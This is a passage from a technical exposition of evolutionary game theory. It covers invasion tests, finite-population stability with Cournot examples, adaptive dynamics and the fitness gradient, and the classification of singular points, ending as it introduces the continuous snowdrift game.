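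The two versions of the test can give different barriers unless the payoff is linear in its second argument. Suppose the payoff is −x² + xy², with residents at 0 and mutants at 2. Residents always earn 0. In random pairs, mutants earn −4 against residents and 4 against each other, so they earn more than residents once they exceed half the population. If they play the field, they face an average of 2ε and earn −4 + 8ε², so they need about 71%. Mutants benefit less from each other in the second case because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. Both versions give the same Nash comparison when mutants are extremely rare, so the distinction affects barriers and ties more than clear failures.

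The sex ratio is the best-known case of playing the field, and it ends in a tie. Suppose a fraction s of a parent's offspring are sons, while the fraction in the whole population is m. Every child has one father and one mother, so sons as a group have as many offspring as daughters as a group, and whichever sex is rarer does better per head. A parent's expected number of grandchildren is proportional to

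s/m + (1 − s)/(1 − m).

When m is one half, this equals 2 for every s, so a rare mutant does equally well with any mix of sons and daughters. Suppose that 10% of parents produce only sons, while the rest produce equal numbers of each. The population's fraction of sons rises to 55%. The mutants' payoff is then 1.82 and the residents' is 2.02, because the residents have some daughters. Any other mutant sex ratio also makes the sex the mutants overproduce more common, which lowers their payoff relative to the residents'. An equal sex ratio therefore passes the ESS test.

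### Small populations

The derivation assumed that mutants and residents face the same mix of opponents. In a small population they do not. A single mutant never meets a mutant, while each resident may meet one, and that encounter can noticeably change the resident's payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to this case. The candidate must do at least as well as a single deviant, after the deviation. For a population of two, x* must satisfy

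π(y, x*) ≤ π(x*, y).

The Nash condition has π(x*, x*) on the right instead, so it compares the deviant's payoff with what the deviant earned before deviating, whereas Schaffer's condition compares it with what the opponent earns after the deviation.

In the Cournot market of the earlier sections, two firms that each produce 4 earn 16 apiece. If one firm moves to 6, the price falls from 4 to 2. That firm now earns 12 instead of 16, but its rival earns only 8. If survival or imitation depends on which firm earns more, the move succeeds.

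The output that resists invasion is 6. When both firms produce it, the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm that cuts back to 3 raises the price to 3 and earns 9, but its rival earns 18. In general, if one firm produces q and the other r, the first firm's lead is (q − r)(12 − q − r). As long as the price stays positive, this lead is greatest at q = 6, whatever r is. (A firm that goes above 6 when its rival is already there leaves the price at zero, so the two tie. With any production cost, the firm that produces more would fall behind.)

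This happens because all firms sell at the same price. While that price is above the cost of production, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so a larger output beats a smaller one until the price falls to cost. Economists call this the Walrasian or competitive outcome, and normally expect it in markets with so many firms that none can influence the price. Here it arises with two firms, even though each has a large influence on the price.

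Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this result against Milton Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. A firm with market power may survive better by giving up some profit if this reduces its rivals' profits by more. Biologists call this spite, though it requires no ill will.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to any number of firms and derived it from a dynamic model. In each period, firms copy an output that earned the highest profit in the previous period, and very occasionally a firm experiments. In the long run, the market spends nearly all its time at the competitive output. As in the three-firm market of the first section, if one firm experiments with the competitive output, the others raise their output to match it, while a firm that tries a lower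 output returns to the competitive one.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005), in *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior*, found the same pattern in many games where a player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on the total of all players' strategies. The main condition is that players benefit less from raising their own strategy when the total is higher. A strategy that would be best if the player could not affect the total then resists invasion by any number of players who all switch to the same alternative. In one of their examples, each contestant's chance of winning a prize is its share of total spending. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25 at the Nash equilibrium and gains 25 on average. A contestant that raises its spending to 50 gains less, 16.7, but its rival gains only 8.3. The spending level that resists invasion is 50 each, so together the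 contestants spend as much as the prize is worth.

Nash equilibria can also fail Schaffer's test in the running example. With a = −1, b = 3 and strategies from −10 to 10, the two-player game has Nash equilibria at −10, 0 and 10. When both players choose 10, each earns 200. If one moves to 9, it earns 189 and the other earns 170. The term bxy is the same for both players, so it doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs, and the player whose strategy is closer to 0 always earns more. Only 0 therefore resists invasion in a population of two, although all three strategies resist it in a large population.

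Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, show when the two tests agree. With smooth payoffs and an isolated equilibrium inside the interval, they can agree only if a very small deviation leaves the other players' payoffs unchanged to first order. The Cournot market fails this condition. When both firms produce 4, a firm that increases its output by 0.1 loses only 0.01, because its own profit is at a peak. Its rival loses 0.4, because the rival's profit is not at a peak with respect to the first firm's output. The tests do agree when firms compete on price with the same constant cost per unit. A firm that profits by undercutting also takes its rivals' customers, so its profit rises both in absolute terms and relative to theirs.

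How small does a population have to be for this to matter? Suppose that N firms meet in random pairs, each pair forming its own two-firm market, and that a deviant has to beat the average of all the other firms. The output that resists invasion is then

12 / (3 − 1/(N − 1)).

This output is 6 for two firms, 4.5 for four, 4.15 for ten and 4.01 for a hundred. In a very large population it is practically 4, the Nash output. A deviant still harms the firm it meets, but that firm is one of thousands, so the residents' average payoff hardly changes. Mutants producing 6 would earn 12 on average, compared with 16 for residents.

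Whether a mutant can invade depends on who copies whom as well as on population size. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard replicator equation rules out spite, and they propose a version in which selection acts on local outcomes. If each firm in the example above compares itself only with the rival it has just met, a firm at 4 that meets a firm at 6 sees that it earned 8 while its rival earned 12, and it switches to 6, so 6 can spread even among thousands of firms.

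The competitive outcome also depends on details of the copying process. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that Vega-Redondo's result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, although the competitive output still predicted behaviour well in their experiments. Suppose firm A produces for free, firm B pays 0.1 per unit, and both produce 6. If A cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 0.1. A earns 0.59 and B earns nothing, so B copies the lower output. A's cost advantage outweighs the small penalty for producing less, so the market can drift away from the competitive output. Memory also matters, because a firm that remembers earning 16 at an output of 4 has little reason to copy a rival that now earns 12. Alós-Ferrer and Ania describe an earlier result by Alós-Ferrer that, under certain conditions, every output from the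 Nash level to the competitive level can persist in the long run if firms have such memories.

### What a paper means by "ESS"

Researchers have coined many terms for evolutionary stability. In *Evolutionary Stability in Ecological Populations*, Apaloo traces the theory back to essentially three concepts, one of which is the ESS. Authors use even this term differently, so the inequality they write down is the safest guide to what they mean.

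| Condition in the paper | What the strategy must resist | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| π(y, x*) < π(x*, x*) for every y, or π₁ = 0 and π₁₁ < 0 for nearby y | Mutants too rare to meet each other | Strict Nash equilibrium, or its local version |
| Mutants earn less for all small enough ε, or the two-part condition with a rule for ties | Rare mutants, where "rare" may depend on the mutant | Maynard Smith and Price's ESS |
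| Mutants earn less for all ε below one limit that applies to every mutant | Any mutant group below that share | Uninvadable strategy, uniform invasion barrier |
| A single deviant earns no more than the others earn after it deviates | One deviant in a population of N | Finite-population ESS, evolutionary equilibrium |

These definitions give different results for games described above. The equal sex ratio fails the first definition, because every mutant ties, but passes the second. For the payoff −x⁴ + 4xy, the strategy 0 passes the first two but fails the third. The Cournot output of 4 passes the first three in a large population whose members meet in random pairs, but fails the fourth when there are only two firms.

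The "S" in "ESS" can stand for "strategy" or "state". Taylor and Jonker wrote about evolutionarily stable states, meaning the proportions in which a population uses different strategies. An evolutionarily stable strategy is something an individual does, which may include randomising. In the war of attrition, the equilibrium distribution is a stable strategy if every animal draws a new waiting time for each contest. If each animal instead always waits the same time, the distribution of times across the population is a stable state, but no individual uses a strategy that would be stable if everyone adopted it.

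## Following the fitness gradient and comparing it with best responses

The invasion test compares one resident strategy with one mutant. If the mutant takes over, it becomes the new resident, and another mutant may replace it. When each mutant differs only slightly from the resident, a single function, the fitness gradient, predicts where this sequence leads.

### From one invasion to a path

Suppose everyone uses x and a rare mutant uses x + h, where h is a small positive or negative number. The mutant's advantage over the residents is

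π(x + h, x) − π(x, x) ≈ hπ₁(x, x).

Mutants slightly above x can therefore invade if the gradient is positive, and those slightly below x if it is negative.

The fitness gradient is the derivative of π(x, y) with respect to x, with y held fixed, evaluated at y = x. In the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy, the derivative is 2ax + by, so the gradient is (2a + b)x. Setting y = x before differentiating gives 2(a + b)x, which is the slope of the population's average payoff and can differ in sign from the gradient.

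If steps are small and the gradient is not close to zero, a mutant that invades replaces the residents instead of coexisting with them. This is because the mutants' advantage in encounters with other mutants, π(x + h, x + h) − π(x, x + h), is about hπ₁(x, x), as it is in encounters with residents. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, mutants at 3.9 in a population at 4 earn 0.19 more than residents do against a resident, and 0.205 more against a mutant. They therefore earn more than residents whatever their share of the population, and replace them.

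The speed of the process depends on luck as well as on payoffs. Even a mutant with an advantage usually dies out by chance while it is rare, and its probability of escaping this fate is roughly proportional to its advantage, hπ₁(x, x). Each mutant that succeeds moves the population by h. The average speed is therefore proportional to h² times the gradient, so halving the size of mutations makes evolution four times slower. Choosing a suitable unit of time removes the constants and leaves

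dx/dt = π₁(x, x).

Biologists call this the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics. In *The dynamical theory of coevolution*, Dieckmann and Law (1996) derived it from a model of individual births and deaths, in which the resident strategy follows a random walk that selection pushes in one direction. The equation is a first approximation to the average path. They also calculated corrections for larger mutations, which can shift the points where evolution stops and slow the approach to them.

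Metz (2012) lists the assumptions. Reproduction is clonal, so offspring inherit their parent's strategy unless they mutate. Mutations have small effects and are rare, so the population is nearly uniform again before the next successful mutant appears. Birth and death rates vary smoothly with the strategy, and the population settles into some regular state between invasions. Metz adds that the results often hold under much weaker conditions.

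### Drawing the flow lines

With one trait, the flow lines are arrows along an interval:

1. Calculate π₁(x, x) and find the singular points, where it is zero.
2. Work out its sign between these points. Draw an arrow upwards where it is positive and downwards where it is negative.
3. Check the ends of the interval. If the gradient is positive at the top end, or negative at the bottom end, a population that arrives there stays.

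The running example has only one singular point, so take a payoff with more:

π(x, y) = −x² + 3xy − xy³,

with strategies from −2 to 2. The derivative in x is −2x + 3y − y³, so the gradient is x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1.

| Resident strategy | Gradient at the midpoint | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 1.875 | up to −1 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.375 | down to −1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.375 | up to 1 |
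| 1 to 2 | −1.875 | down to 1 |

Populations that start above 0 end at 1, and those that start below 0 end at −1. The points −1 and 1 are convergence stable, because the gradient is positive just below them and negative just above them. The gradient is zero at 0, so a population exactly there stays put, but any small shift moves it toward −1 or 1.

The derivative of the gradient with respect to the resident strategy x gives the same information without a table. Both arguments of π₁(x, x) change with x, so this derivative is π₁₁ + π₁₂. A singular point is convergence stable if the sum is negative there and not if it is positive. In the example, π₁₁ is −2 everywhere, while π₁₂ is 3 at the point 0 and zero at −1 and 1, so the sum is 1 at the point 0 and −2 at the other two.

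The equation also determines how quickly the population moves. In the running example, its solution is x(t) = x(0)e^((2a+b)t). With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a population starting at 4 takes 1.4 units of time to reach 2 but 12 units to reach 0.01, because the gradient shrinks as the population approaches 0.

When no simple formula exists for the gradient, biologists often draw a pairwise invasibility plot. The resident's strategy runs along the horizontal axis and the mutant's along the vertical, and shading marks the pairs in which the mutant earns more than the residents. If the area just above the diagonal is shaded, the population moves up. For a = −1 and b = 1.5, the shaded area lies between the lines x/2 and x, so mutants between 2 and 4 can invade a population at 4. Unlike the arrows, the plot also shows which larger mutations would succeed.

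Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, used such plots for a trait that affects payoffs only indirectly. In their model, players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the evolving trait is their sensitivity to differences in payoff. They started simulated populations at zero sensitivity, where players ignore payoffs and choose at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, sensitivity kept rising. In a snowdrift game, where each player does best by choosing the opposite action to the other, it levelled off well below 6. A less sensitive player more often abandons the outcome that suits it less. Its more sensitive opponent then adjusts, and both can end up at the outcome the less sensitive player prefers. The plots showed the same directions of change as the simulations.

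### How the gradient relates to best responses

Suppose that the payoff is strictly concave in a player's own strategy. Against residents at x, it then rises to a single peak at the best response BR(x) and falls beyond it. The gradient at x is therefore positive if BR(x) lies above x and negative if it lies below, so it points from x towards BR(x). Inside the interval, the gradient is zero only where x is the best response to itself, which is where the best-response curve meets the line y = x.

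In the example with three singular points, the best response to y is (3y − y³)/2. The population moves up from 0.5, where the best response is about 0.69, and down from 1.5, where it is about 0.56.

The slope of the best-response curve shows whether the gradient leads back to a crossing. The best response satisfies π₁(BR(y), y) = 0 for every y. Differentiating this in y gives π₁₁BR′(y) + π₁₂ = 0, so

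BR′ = −π₁₂/π₁₁.

The crossing is convergence stable if π₁₁ + π₁₂ < 0. At a strict equilibrium with π₁₁ < 0, dividing by π₁₁ reverses the inequality and gives 1 + π₁₂/π₁₁ > 0, which is the same as BR′ < 1. (If the slope is exactly 1, higher derivatives decide.)

If the slope of the best-response curve at a crossing is below 1, the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it as x increases. When the residents shift up by 1, the best response shifts up by less than 1, so it now lies below them and the gradient points back down. If the slope is above 1, the best response moves further than the residents did, and they follow it away from the crossing. In the running example with a = −1, the slope is b/2, so the population returns to 0 when b = 1.5 (slope 0.75) and moves away from 0 when b = 3 (slope 1.5). In the example with three crossings, the slope is 1.5 at the middle one and zero at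 the outer two.

This test has no lower limit on the slope, but if everyone jumps to the best response at once, the population reaches the crossing only if the slope lies between −1 and 1. With a = −1 and b = −3, for example, the slope is −1.5. A population that starts at 4 and follows the gradient moves smoothly down to 0. If all its members switched to the best response together, they would go from 4 to −6, then to 9, then to the end of the interval at −10, and then alternate between 10 and −10.

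The jumps fail because they overshoot. Mathä shows that if a population instead moves gradually towards its current best response, so that dx/dt = BR(x) − x, the condition is again π₁₁ + π₁₂ < 0. In the running example with a = −1, the gradient equals 2(BR(x) − x) while the best response stays inside the interval, so the two rules follow the same path and the gradient takes half the time.

### Where they part

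Without concavity, the gradient says little about the best response. Take a = 1, b = −3 and strategies from −1 to 1, with residents at 0.2. A mutant at x earns x² − 0.6x:

| Mutant's strategy | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 (resident) | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1.6 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.4 |

The best response is −1, which earns 1.68 more than the residents do. The gradient is −0.2, so small mutations move the population slowly down. The gradient shrinks to zero as the population approaches 0, so the population stops there, far from −1. At 0, the best responses are −1 and 1, which both earn 1 while the residents earn 0.

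In this case the gradient and the best response at least lie in the same direction from the residents, but with a = 1 and b = −1 they lie in opposite directions. Against residents at 0.2, the payoff is x² − 0.2x, so −1 earns 1.2 and is again the best response. But the gradient is +0.2, so a mutant slightly above the residents earns more than they do. The population climbs to 1, the opposite end from its best response, and stays there because every nearby mutant earns less than the residents, who earn 0. A mutant at −1 would earn 2.

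Which prediction applies depends on how far a new strategy can be from the current one, as with the local and full invasion tests. In the last example, small steps cannot lead to −1 because strategies just below the residents' strategy have a lower payoff. Concavity makes the distinction matter less because small steps then also lead towards the best response.

### Why average payoff can fall along the way

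The average payoff of a uniform population is π(x, x), which fell along the flow line from 4 to 0 in the first section. When everyone moves, it changes at the rate

π₁(x, x) + π₂(x, x),

where π₂ is the derivative of the payoff in the opponents' strategy. Selection acts only on the first term. The second is the effect on everyone else, which mutants and residents share equally while mutants are rare.

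In the earlier example, a large population of firms meets in random pairs, each pair in its own Cournot market. If every firm produces q, the fitness gradient is 12 − 3q, which is zero at the Nash output of 4. Average profit is q(12 − 2q), which has slope 12 − 4q and peaks at q = 3.

If the firms start at an output of 1, each firm's profit rises from 10 to 18 as output increases to 3. The gradient at 3 is still +3. A firm that moves to 3.1 earns 18.29 while its rival's profit falls to 17.7, so the higher output spreads, but once every firm produces 3.1, each earns only 17.98. Output continues to rise until it reaches 4, where each firm earns 16. The gradient omits the term π₂ = −q, the harm that a small increase in a firm's output does to its rival.

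Average payoff rises along every flow line if any two players who meet earn the same amount as each other, so that π(x, y) = π(y, x). In that case π₂(x, x) equals π₁(x, x), so the slope of average payoff is twice the fitness gradient.

When payoffs are growth rates, the average payoff may stay constant as the population evolves. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, measure a mutant's fitness by its growth rate when it is rare among residents at their equilibrium numbers. The residents' own growth rate is then zero whatever strategy they use, but the fitness gradient is not zero and the population still evolves.

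The population size changes instead. Cressman and Apaloo add crowding to the running example, so that a population of size N grows at the rate (a + b)x² + 1 − N per head and settles at N = 1 + (a + b)x². With a = −1 and b = 1.5, selection favours a mutant closer to 0 at each step, and the population shrinks from size 9 to size 1 as x evolves from 4 to 0.

### How rare and how small mutations must be

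Both "rare" and "small" need a standard of comparison. Bovier and Kraut supply one with a model in which individuals give birth, die and compete at random. Let K set the size of the population, μ the probability that a newborn is a mutant, and σ the size of a mutation. Early proofs let K become infinite and μ shrink to zero first, and only afterwards reduced σ. Bovier and Kraut present a theorem in which all three change together. The population follows the canonical equation in the limit of large K if, for some α > 0,

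K^(−1/2+α) ≪ σ ≪ 1 and e^(−K^α) ≪ μ ≪ σ^(1+α)/(K ln K),

where ≪ means "vanishingly small compared with".

The lower limit on σ is needed because the number of residents fluctuates randomly by a fraction of about 1/√K, which changes how much competition a mutant faces. A mutant's advantage is roughly proportional to σ, so if σ is too small, the fluctuations can hide it. A successful mutant takes a time of about (ln K)/σ to spread, and the upper limit on μ ensures that another one almost never appears during that time. The lower limit on μ keeps the waits between mutations short enough that the population doesn't drift far from its equilibrium size.

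For example, ignoring constants, a population of a million with mutations of size 0.01 has fluctuations of about 0.001, comfortably below the mutation size. But μ must be well below one in a billion. If μ is one in 100 billion, the population produces a mutant once in 100,000 lifetimes. About one in a hundred mutants takes over, and the strategy must shift a hundred times to change by 1, which takes about a billion lifetimes.

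These figures imply evolution far too slow for many real traits. *From stochastic individual-based models to free-boundary Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2026) makes this objection to approaches that assume very rare mutations, and instead assumes mutations that are small but not rare. This leads to a different kind of equation, which tracks how common each trait value is on a logarithmic scale. Metz, whom Bovier and Kraut quote, also accepts that ecological and evolutionary timescales are rarely so separate in nature, but thinks that arguments that assume this separation often give roughly correct results.

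The theorem also covers only one trait and a population that starts out uniform, and the motion it describes ends where the gradient vanishes. Bovier and Kraut only conjecture what happens afterwards in the joint limit, including how long a population takes to split in two at points where it can split.

### Populations that vary

A second derivation of the equation starts from a population whose members already differ, as they do in most real species, instead of relying on rare mutations. It follows the average strategy. Day and Taylor explain that if each strategy's share grows in proportion to its relative payoff, the average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between strategy and payoff. The average therefore rises when members with higher strategies tend to earn more.

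If the payoff is nearly linear over the range of strategies present, this covariance is approximately the variance of the strategies times the payoff gradient at their average. The variance takes the place of the supply of mutations, so a population without variation cannot change.

With a = −1 and b = 1.5, suppose half the population uses 3 and half uses 5. Against the average of 4, they earn 9 and 5. The variance is 1 and the covariance is −2, so the approximation, 1 × (−2), is exact. It is exact despite the curved payoff because the strategies lie symmetrically around their average. Now suppose that 80% use 3.5 and 20% use 6. The average is still 4 and the variance still 1, but the covariance is −3.5. The few individuals at 6 earn nothing, compared with 8.75 for the rest, and as they disappear, the average falls much faster than the gradient predicts. Cressman and Apaloo therefore regard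 the canonical equation as a heuristic for the average that leaves out the effects of diversity.

Day and Taylor also point out that the replicator equation is a special case of the covariance form. If there are two actions and a share p of the population uses the first, the variance is p(1 − p) and the gradient is the first action's payoff minus the second's. Multiplying the variance by the gradient gives the rate of change of p in the replicator equation.

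### Several traits

An animal's payoff may depend on its body size and its horn length together. The gradient then has one component for each trait, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = G∇π,

where x is the list of average traits, ∇π is the list of gradients, and G is a matrix with the variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. In Day and Taylor's version, G describes the variation already present in the population. Dieckmann and Law's version has the same form, but the variances and covariances are those of new mutations, and the population's size and mutation rate set the speed.

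With two traits, we can draw the flow lines by calculating G∇π at many points in the plane and following the arrows. These lines need not run in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is +1 for body size and −0.2 for horn length, both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. Body size then rises at a rate of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and horn length at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Horn length rises even though shorter horns would increase fitness, because larger animals tend to have longer horns and selection on body size is stronger.

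Such correlations can decide whether a population returns to an equilibrium at all. Take an individual with traits u and v, in a population where v averages V, and let its payoff be

−½u² − ½v² + 4uV.

If everyone is at zero for both traits, any deviation loses, so this is a strict Nash equilibrium. In a uniform population at (u, v), the gradient is 4v − u for the first trait and −v for the second. At a starting point of u = 2 and v = 1, the gradient is therefore +2 for u and −1 for v. If the traits vary independently with variances of 1, v falls steadily to 0, while u rises to about 2.4 before also falling to 0. If the payoffs and variances are the same but the traits have a covariance of 0.8, u initially rises at a rate of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and v at 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The second trait rises despite its negative gradient because individuals with more of both traits gain more from u than they lose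 from v. The population moves directly away from the equilibrium and continues to do so.

Leimar (2009), in *Multidimensional convergence stability*, calls an equilibrium strongly convergence stable if populations near it return to it whatever the genetic correlations between traits, even if those correlations change gradually along the way. Geritz (2016) calls such equilibria "strongly attracting". Borderline cases aside, an equilibrium has this property exactly when the matrix π₁₁ + π₁₂ is negative definite. This means that for any small shift of the population away from the equilibrium, multiplying the shift in each trait by the gradient for that trait and adding the results gives a negative number, so the gradient always points at least partly back toward the equilibrium.

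In the example, the sum is −u² + 4uv − v². At u = 2 and v = 1 it equals 3, so the equilibrium fails. If the coefficient 4 in the payoff were 1, the sum would be −u² + uv − v², which is negative for every nonzero shift, and no correlation could make the population leave the equilibrium. The sum can be positive once the coefficient exceeds 2.

Near an equilibrium, moving gradually towards the best response is equivalent to following the gradient with G equal to the negative inverse of π₁₁. If π₁₁ is negative definite, this G is a valid covariance matrix, so a strongly convergence stable equilibrium also attracts a population that moves gradually towards its best response. The converse fails in the example with coefficient 4, where moving towards the best response is equivalent to having independent traits with variances of 1. The population then returns to an equilibrium from which correlated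 traits would drive it away. This cannot happen with a single trait, because G is then a positive number that only changes the speed. Kisdi (2006) notes that when two species or strategies evolve together, convergence can similarly depend on which of them evolves faster.

Leimar also considered a stricter requirement. An equilibrium is absolutely convergence stable if every sequence of small mutations leads to it, provided each mutant can invade when it appears. The mutations can arrive in any order and combine effects on several traits in any way. Apart from simplified models, equilibria with several traits generally fail this requirement, so some sequence of individually advantageous mutations avoids them. Many more are strongly convergence stable, but Leimar found that most equilibria do not meet that condition either. For most equilibria with several traits, then, the payoffs alone do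 not determine whether a population will reach them, and predicting this also requires data on how the traits vary together.

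## Classifying the points where the gradient vanishes

A population that evolves by small steps can come to rest inside the interval only at a singular point, where the fitness gradient is zero. Whether it stays there depends on second derivatives, because the first-order effect of a small mutation is zero. For a single trait there are three tests, which use derivatives evaluated at the singular point x*.

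- If π₁₁ < 0, no nearby mutant can invade a population at x*, so x* is a strict Nash equilibrium, at least locally.
- If π₁₁ + π₁₂ < 0, x* is convergence stable, so small steps lead a nearby population to it.
- If ½π₁₁ + π₁₂ < 0, x* is a neighbourhood invader strategy, or NIS. A few mutants using x* can then invade a population that uses any nearby strategy.

A strict equilibrium that is also convergence stable is a continuously stable strategy, or CSS. Some writers call an NIS a "good invader".

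### Where the tests come from

Suppose the residents use x* + v and a mutant uses x* + u, where u and v are small and may be negative. Since π₁ is zero at x*, the Taylor expansion of the mutant's payoff to second order is

π(x* + u, x* + v) ≈ π(x*, x*) + π₂v + ½π₁₁u² + π₁₂uv + ½π₂₂v².

Setting u = v gives the residents' payoff. When we subtract it, the terms that depend only on the residents cancel, and the mutant's advantage is approximately

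(u − v)[½π₁₁(u + v) + π₁₂v].

All three tests follow from this formula:

- If the residents are at x*, then v = 0 and the advantage is ½π₁₁u². It is negative for every mutant if π₁₁ is negative.
- If the mutant is very close to the residents, then u + v is about 2v and the advantage is about (u − v)v(π₁₁ + π₁₂). When the sum in brackets is negative, a mutant gains by being slightly closer to x* than the residents are.
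- If the mutant is at x*, then u = 0 and the advantage is −v²(½π₁₁ + π₁₂). It is positive when ½π₁₁ + π₁₂ is negative.

We can also read the tests off a pairwise invasibility plot. The shading next to the diagonal gives the direction of small steps. A vertical line through x* shows which mutants can invade residents at x*, and a horizontal line shows which residents a mutant at x* can invade.

Three yes-or-no tests would normally allow eight combinations, but Apaloo, Brown and Vincent (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: ESS, convergence stability, and NIS*, showed that only six can occur. The reason is that

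π₁₁ + π₁₂ = ½π₁₁ + (½π₁₁ + π₁₂).

The quantity in the convergence test equals the quantity in the NIS test plus half the quantity in the equilibrium test. If both quantities are negative, their sum is also negative, so a strict equilibrium that is also an NIS must be convergence stable. If both are positive, the point cannot be convergence stable.

### The six cases

In the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy, the second derivatives are π₁₁ = 2a and π₁₂ = b. Therefore, 0 is a strict equilibrium if a < 0, convergence stable if 2a + b < 0, and an NIS if a + b < 0. In the table, strategies range from −10 to 10 and mutations are small.

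| a, b | Strict equilibrium | Convergence stable | NIS | What a uniform population does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | Moves to 0 and stays. A mutant that jumps straight to 0 can also invade. |
| −1, 1.5 | yes | yes | no | Moves to 0 in small steps and stays. A mutant that jumps straight to 0 fails. |
| −1, 3 | yes | no | no | Stays if it starts exactly at 0. Otherwise it moves to the nearer end. |
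| 1, −3 | no | yes | yes | Moves to 0, where mutants on both sides invade and the population splits. |
| 1, −1.5 | no | no | yes | Moves away from 0, although a mutant that jumped to 0 could invade. |
| 1, 1 | no | no | no | Moves away from 0, and a mutant that jumps to 0 fails. |

The first two rows differ only in what happens to large mutations. In a population at 4 with b = 1.5, the residents earn 8 and a mutant at 0 earns 0, so the population has to approach 0 gradually. With b = 0.5, the residents earn −8, which is less than the mutant at 0 earns.

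In the fifth row, the population moves away from 0 even though a mutant there would do better than the residents. At 4, the residents earn −8 and a mutant at 0 would earn 0. But a mutant at 3.9 earns −8.19 and one at 4.1 earns −7.79, so small mutations move the population upward.

According to Apaloo, Brown and Vincent, the literature contains so many names for evolutionary stability partly because one simple model can produce all six cases. They found that most of these names refer to one of the three properties or a combination of them.

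### Equilibria that populations move away from

With a = −1 and b = 3, the strategy 0 is the best response to itself, and no rare mutant can invade it. But a population that starts at 0.1 moves away from 0, doubling its distance every 0.69 units of time, and reaches 10 after about 4.6 units.

The two second derivatives explain this. If everyone shifts from 0 to 1, an individual's own shift changes its incentive to go higher by π₁₁ = −2, and the others' shift changes it by π₁₂ = +3. The net effect is +1, so the individual gains by going further still. The Nash test doesn't detect this because it considers an individual deviating alone, which leaves out the effect of the others' shift.

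A population may nevertheless be at such a point if the payoffs have changed. Suppose it settled at 0 when b was 1.5, and b then rises slowly to 3. The point remains a strict equilibrium throughout, and the population doesn't visibly change as b passes 2. But once b is above 2, any small shift of the whole population away from 0 grows instead of shrinking.

Equilibria of this kind arise naturally when joint efforts have increasing returns. Suppose two partners each invest between 0 and 1 in a project. Each receives s + s² from their total investment s and pays 1.5x + 1.5x² for its own investment x. If one invests 0.5, the other's best response is also 0.5, and π₁₁ is −1, so this is a strict equilibrium. But the gradient is x − 0.5, so investment moves away from 0.5 if the population starts on either side of it. In a population where everyone invests 0.6, the residents earn 1.2, a mutant at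 0.7 earns 1.205 and one at 0.5 earns 1.185. Investment therefore rises to 1, where everyone earns 3. If the population starts at 0.4, investment and earnings both fall to zero.

The equilibrium at 0.5 is a poor prediction of what such partners will do, but it is worth finding because it separates the starting points that lead to full investment from those that lead to none.

### Branching points

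Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1996), in *Evolutionary Singular Strategies and the Adaptive Growth and Branching of the Evolutionary Tree*, drew attention to branching points, which attract a population from far away but where it then splits in two. These points are convergence stable, but π₁₁ is positive, so a population there is at a fitness minimum and mutants on both sides can invade. Some authors have called them "evolutionarily stable minima", but Cressman and Apaloo object to this name because readers easily confuse it with the ESS.

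The running example with a = 1 and b = −3 shows each step. A population at 4 moves down towards 0. It can begin to split slightly before it reaches 0, because mutants both below 0.1 and above 0.2 can invade a population at 0.1.

Suppose the population does reach 0 and a mutant at 0.1 appears. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, their advantage is 0.01(1 − 3ε), so they spread until they make up a third of the population, and the two types coexist. The population's average is now 0.033, and a new mutant at z earns z² − 0.1z, while both existing types earn zero. A mutant between them, at 0.05, earns −0.0025, while mutants outside them, at −0.1 or 0.2, earn 0.02. Each later replacement therefore moves the two types further apart, until half the population is at −10 and half at 10.

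Geritz and colleagues added a fourth criterion to the three tests: whether two strategies near x* can each invade the other. From the formula for the mutant's advantage, the advantage of u among residents at v plus that of v among residents at u is

−π₁₂(u − v)².

Both can be positive only if π₁₂ is negative, so that an individual gains less from raising its strategy when the others' strategies are higher. Every branching point meets this condition, because π₁₁ + π₁₂ can't be negative when π₁₁ is positive unless π₁₂ is negative. Coexistence alone does not drive the types apart, though. If payoffs are quadratic and two types at x₁ and x₂ have settled at equal payoffs, the advantage of a new mutant at z is

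½π₁₁(z − x₁)(z − x₂).

If π₁₁ is positive, mutants outside the two types do better and the types diverge. If it is negative, mutants between them do better and the types approach each other.

A population can split into more than two types. In a standard model of competition described by Cressman and Apaloo, individuals compete most with others like themselves, and the environment supports fewer individuals the further their trait is from an optimum. If the range of traits that the environment supports is wide enough compared with the range over which individuals compete, each new group of strategies is again at fitness minima, so the population keeps branching and eventually approaches a bell-shaped distribution of traits.

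### The continuous snowdrift game

The best-known example of branching concerns cooperation. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, analysed a game named after a story about people stuck behind a snowdrift. Anyone's shovelling benefits everyone, including the person who does it, but each would rather leave the work to the others. In the continuous version, a player invests an amount x between 0 and 1, its partner invests y, and its payoff is

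π(x, y) = B(x + y) − C(x),

with benefits B(s) = b₂s² + b₁s and costs C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, mentions yeast cells as a possible case. They secrete an enzyme that turns sugar in their surroundings into food, and neighbouring cells can eat the food without producing any enzyme.

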